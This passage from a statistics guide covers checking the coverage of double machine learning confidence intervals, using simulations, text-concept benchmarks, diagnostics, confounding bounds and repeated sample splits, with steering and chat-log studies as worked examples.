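The true value used to check coverage also has to match the estimand. If the claim is about politeness as people label it, the true value is 0.2 in every repetition, and the interval should miss it when the learned direction captures something other than politeness. If the claim is about one learned direction, the researcher has to calculate the true coefficient for the direction learned in each repetition.

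The pool should be much larger than each sample. Drawing 1,000 requests from 10,000 without replacement makes the variation from sampling requests about 5% too small, so the measured coverage is slightly too high. Drawing with replacement avoids this, but all copies of a request must then go in the same fold.

In a steering study with a fixed vector, the researcher can check coverage without simulating outcomes. They can steer a pool of 20,000 requests once, treat the average effect as the truth, and count how often intervals from repeated samples of 400 requests contain it.

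### Why a small bias can ruin coverage

Coverage depends on how large the bias is relative to the standard error. A bias of half a standard error lowers the coverage of a 95% interval to 92%, one standard error lowers it to 83%, and two lower it to 48%. More data shrinks the standard error, so coverage falls unless the bias shrinks at least as fast.

Xu, Ma and Xiang (2026), in *Analytical and Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for Double Machine Learning*, measured this on simulated tabular data. They tested five learners in six settings, with samples of 1,000 and 3,000. Each setting had 500 repetitions, except the one with 60 controls, which had 300. These are some of their results for the standard DML interval:

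| Setting and true effect | Learner | Bias, n = 1,000 | Bias, n = 3,000 | Coverage, n = 1,000 | Coverage, n = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0.6 | Ordinary regression | 0.001 | 0.001 | 93.0% | 95.4% |
| Linear, 0.6 | Random forest | −0.043 | −0.035 | 79.2% | 59.4% |
| Nonlinear, 0.6 | Ordinary regression | 0.214 | 0.213 | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Nonlinear, 0.6 | Random forest | 0.019 | 0.004 | 95.8% | 97.6% |
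| Nonlinear, 5 | Random forest | 0.031 | 0.022 | 87.0% | 74.8% |
| 60 controls, 5 | LightGBM (boosted trees) | −0.061 | −0.457 | 92.3% | 19.3% |

In the linear setting, the random forest's bias at n = 3,000 was only 6% of the true effect, and smaller than at n = 1,000. But the standard error fell from 0.036 to 0.020, so the intervals covered the true effect less often. In the setting with 60 controls, none of the intervals from the other four learners covered the true effect at either sample size.

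Raising the true effect from 0.6 to 5 in the nonlinear setting changed the bias of LightGBM from about −0.02 to −0.17, but the bias of ordinary regression stayed at 0.21. The outcome model has to predict θm(X) + g(X), so errors about m(X) matter more when θ is larger. In ordinary regression, the matching errors in the outcome and treatment models cancel exactly, but in boosted trees they need not cancel. A coverage test should therefore use an effect of about the size the researcher expects.

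Bootstrapping the whole DML procedure didn't reliably help. In one setting with a binary treatment and n = 3,000, the random forest's standard interval covered the true effect 98.2% of the time, while its bootstrap interval covered it 3.0% of the time. One likely reason is that resampling with replacement puts copies of the same observation in different folds, so the learners are trained on some of the observations they predict.

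When a setting suits the learner, the standard interval covers the truth about as often as the theory predicts. For example, coverage was 95.2% in a partially linear simulation for the software package *DoubleML* (2021).

### Simulations that flatter the method

A coverage test can give a reassuring result because of how the researcher built the outcomes. Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations*, show why. When a researcher controls for an embedding of a text instead of the text itself, the interval is for the effect adjusted for what the embedding contains. The true effect differs from it by

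θ* − θ_φ = E[(g* − g_φ)(α* − α_φ)]

Here g* is the expected outcome given the treatment and the full text, and g_φ is the expected outcome given the treatment and the embedding. The weights in the doubly robust score are α* when computed from the full text and α_φ when computed from the embedding.

If the researcher generates outcomes from the same embedding used as the control, g* equals g_φ, so the difference is zero by construction. The simulation then tests the learners but not the controls. To test both, the outcomes should depend on something the analysis doesn't receive, such as human labels or another model's embedding.

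Feldman and colleagues' simulations have this weakness, and so do some of Schulte and colleagues' experiments. In those, Schulte and colleagues compressed the representation of each chest X-ray or film review to five numbers, used those numbers to create the confounding, and then adjusted for the same representation. In other experiments, they created the confounding from the X-ray's diagnosis or the review's sentiment label, which is a fairer test because the representation might not contain that information. With only five simulations, the true coverage could be as low as 55% even if all five intervals contained the truth.

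Using the same kind of learner to generate and analyse the simulated data also makes the method look better. In the 401(k) simulation where DML had 94.5% coverage, Ahrens and colleagues used random forests for both.

| Study | Source of the simulated confounding | Data | Repetitions | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gui and Veitch | Attributes of real reviews | 10,685 reviews | 100 per setting | 57–87% |
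| Imai and Nakamura | Topic and sentiment, withheld from the analysis | 4,000 biographies | 200 | Near 95% if the concept and confounders are separable, poor otherwise |
| Imai and Nakamura, varying the sample size | The same | 1,000 to 4,000 biographies | 1,000 | Near 95% at every size |
| Schulte and colleagues | Labels, or a compressed version of the control | Film reviews and X-rays | 5 | Too few to tell |

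When Gui and Veitch kept only the 50 simulated datasets where their outcome model was most accurate, the highest coverage in each setting was almost 95%. A researcher with real data can't make this selection, because it requires knowing the true outcome function.

### Benchmarks with known concept effects

Benchmarks are an alternative to simulated outcomes. The best known is CEBaB, which Abraham and colleagues released in 2022. It contains short restaurant reviews, each paired with versions in which a person rewrote one aspect, such as the food or the service. Comparing a model's predictions on the original and a rewritten version gives a reference for how much that aspect affects the prediction.

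Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, point out that human edits only approximate what the author would have written if the concept had been different. Their benchmark specifies the whole process that generates each text. Equations determine the concepts, and GPT-4o turns them into a nurse's interview, a post about symptoms or a job applicant's statement. To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, update every concept that depends on it, and generate the text again with the same writer profile, template and deterministic settings.

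Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. The best method matched each text to a similar existing text with the changed concept, using embeddings from a model trained on the task. It ranked pairs of effects correctly 74% of the time. Asking a language model to write the counterfactual gave the correct ranking only 49% of the time, although this method had beaten matching on CEBaB. They suggest it did better there because language models are good at imitating human edits, which CEBaB rewards.

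Both benchmarks' standard scores measure the distance between an estimated effect and the reference, and LIBERTy adds the ranking score, but none of these scores tests intervals. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) quantifies uncertainty on restaurant reviews of this kind, but only for predicted labels, and it leaves out the counterfactuals.

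LIBERTy could support a coverage test, because a researcher can generate new texts for every repetition. Two precautions are necessary:

- **The estimands must match.** In the job-application data, gender affects the hiring label only through features such as education and work experience, so changing gender also changes those features. An analysis that controls for education estimates a different effect, and its interval could miss the reference while being valid for its own estimand.
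- **The reference has its own sampling error.** The job-application data contain 998 pairs. Spread evenly over eight concepts, that is about 125 each. If individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average for one concept has a standard error of 0.027. A coverage test needs many more pairs to fix the truth precisely.

### Diagnostics and bad results

A coverage test shows how the procedure performs in a simulated world. Diagnostics look for signs of trouble in the real data.

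**Error on held-out folds.** The researcher should report how much variance the learners explain in the outcome and in the concept on held-out folds. If a learner explains much less than the alternatives, its adjustment is probably incomplete. Ahrens and colleagues also test whether each learner could be the best candidate, and suggest dropping those with a p-value below 0.1 or 0.2. In their MTurk example, the 0.2 threshold kept only two of the twelve learners. A threshold of 0.1 would also have kept a neural network that explained 1.4% of the variance in the outcome, compared with 86% for the best learner. A learner can have a high p-value simply because its errors are too erratic to compare.

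An R² near 1 for the concept model suggests that too little variation is left in the concept, as do many estimated probabilities near 0 or 1 when the concept is binary. The absence of extreme probabilities is less informative, because Imai and Nakamura found that a BERT-based method could produce widely spread probabilities in settings where its estimates were poor.

**Influential observations.** Removing request i changes the DML estimate by approximately

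−D̃ᵢ(Ỹᵢ − θ̂D̃ᵢ) / Σ D̃²

For clustered data, the researcher should add up the numerators within each cluster. It is a bad sign if removing a few requests or one cluster moves the estimate by more than a standard error. Suppose the politeness residual is ±2 for 1% of 4,000 requests and ±0.05 for the rest. Those 40 requests then supply 94% of the variation that determines the estimate, so the normal approximation behind the interval is doubtful.

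**Changes across folds.** With five folds, a slope computed within one fold has a standard error about 2.2 times that of the full estimate, so moderate differences between folds are normal. Larger differences suggest unstable learners or a few influential cases. If the researcher fine-tunes an embedding separately in each fold, the folds may also have different estimands. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues recommend comparing the estimates and the fitted functions across folds.

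**Changes across learners.** If several learners predict about equally well but give clearly different effects, the interval from any one of them is too narrow. Choosing among them afterwards also adds uncertainty. For a choice among tuned representations, Aradillas Fernández and colleagues replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier that depends on how correlated the estimates are and is at most 2.87 with 12 candidates. A multiplier close to 1.96 means that the choice adds little uncertainty.

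*On nearly assumption-free tests of nominal confidence interval coverage for causal parameters* (2019) develops a more formal check that uses the study's own data to test whether the bias is too large for the stated coverage. The check can reveal a bad interval, but it can't prove that an interval is good.

### What the controls might have missed

None of these diagnostics can detect a confounder missing from the controls. Lin and colleagues' bounds address such confounding, but only for the point estimate. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues also account for sampling error.

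Suppose a chat-log study estimates that a one-standard-deviation rise in politeness raises a compliance score, from 0 to 100, by 4.4 points, with a standard error of 1.5. After adjustment, the outcome has a standard deviation of 45 points and 40% of the variance in politeness remains. If the missing information explains a share r of what remains in each, the bias in the partially linear model is at most

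(45/√0.4) · r/√(1 − r)

With r = 1%, the bias is at most 0.7 points. Subtracting that and 1.645 standard errors from the estimate gives a lower limit of about 1.2, so the effect still looks positive. With r = 5%, the bias could be as much as 3.7 points, and the lower limit is −1.7. The limit reaches zero when r is just under 3%.

To judge whether 3% is a lot, the researcher can drop a known control and measure what is lost. If topic accounts for 10% on the same scale, missing information less than a third as strong as topic would be enough to put the effect's sign in doubt.

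### Combining repeated splits

DML estimates depend on how the data are randomly divided into folds. In a study of hospital admission and medical spending, Ahrens and colleagues repeated the procedure with five different divisions. One estimate ranged from $3,204 to $3,486, a spread of 30% of its standard error. Another, based on 163 treated and 65 untreated households, ranged from −$1,857 to −$577, a spread of more than half its standard error.

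They recommend reporting the median estimate over the S splits, with a standard error that includes the disagreement between splits:

θ̂_med = median(θ̂ₛ)

SE_med = √median[SEₛ² + (θ̂ₛ − θ̂_med)²]

The chat-log study might give these results:

| Split | Estimate | Standard error | SE² + (estimate − 4.4)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 2.34 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
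| 4 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 3.37 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 2.29 |

The median estimate is 4.4. The median of the last column is 2.29, so the standard error is 1.51 and the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 7.4. If the estimates had been 1.4, 2.4, 4.4, 6.4 and 7.4, each with a standard error of 1.5, the combined standard error would have been 2.5.

The researcher shouldn't divide the standard error by √5, because all five splits use the same requests. The median ignores how far an outlying split's estimate is from the others, so the researcher should make all the estimates available. Ahrens and colleagues know of no formal reason to prefer the median to the mean.

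### A reporting template

The first column of results describes the steering experiment with 400 requests. The second describes the chat-log study, whose figures are also hypothetical.

| Item | Steering experiment | Chat-log study |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Average change in judged compliance from adding αv at one stated layer, over a stated population of requests | Change in judged compliance per standard deviation of the politeness score, with topic and task type fixed |
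| Unit of independence | Request, with no shared templates | User (4,000 requests from 1,000 users) |
| What was learned, and from which data | v from 250 pairs; layer and strength fixed before the test; no nuisance functions | Direction from the same 250 pairs; outcome and politeness models from the logs, with each user's requests in one fold |
| Estimate and 95% interval | 12 points (7 to 17) | 4.4 points (1.4 to 7.4), median of five splits |
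| Diagnostics | 80 refusals became compliant answers and 32 compliant answers became refusals | Held-out R² of 0.15 for compliance and 0.60 for politeness; splits from 4.1 to 5.3; two other learners gave 3.8 and 4.9; removing the most influential user moved the estimate by 0.3; 93% coverage in 1,000 simulated repetitions |
| Uncertainty left out | Different training pairs; systematic judge errors; other layers, strengths and models | Different training pairs; systematic judge errors; missing confounders, which could put the sign in doubt if they explain about 3% of what remains in both politeness and compliance |
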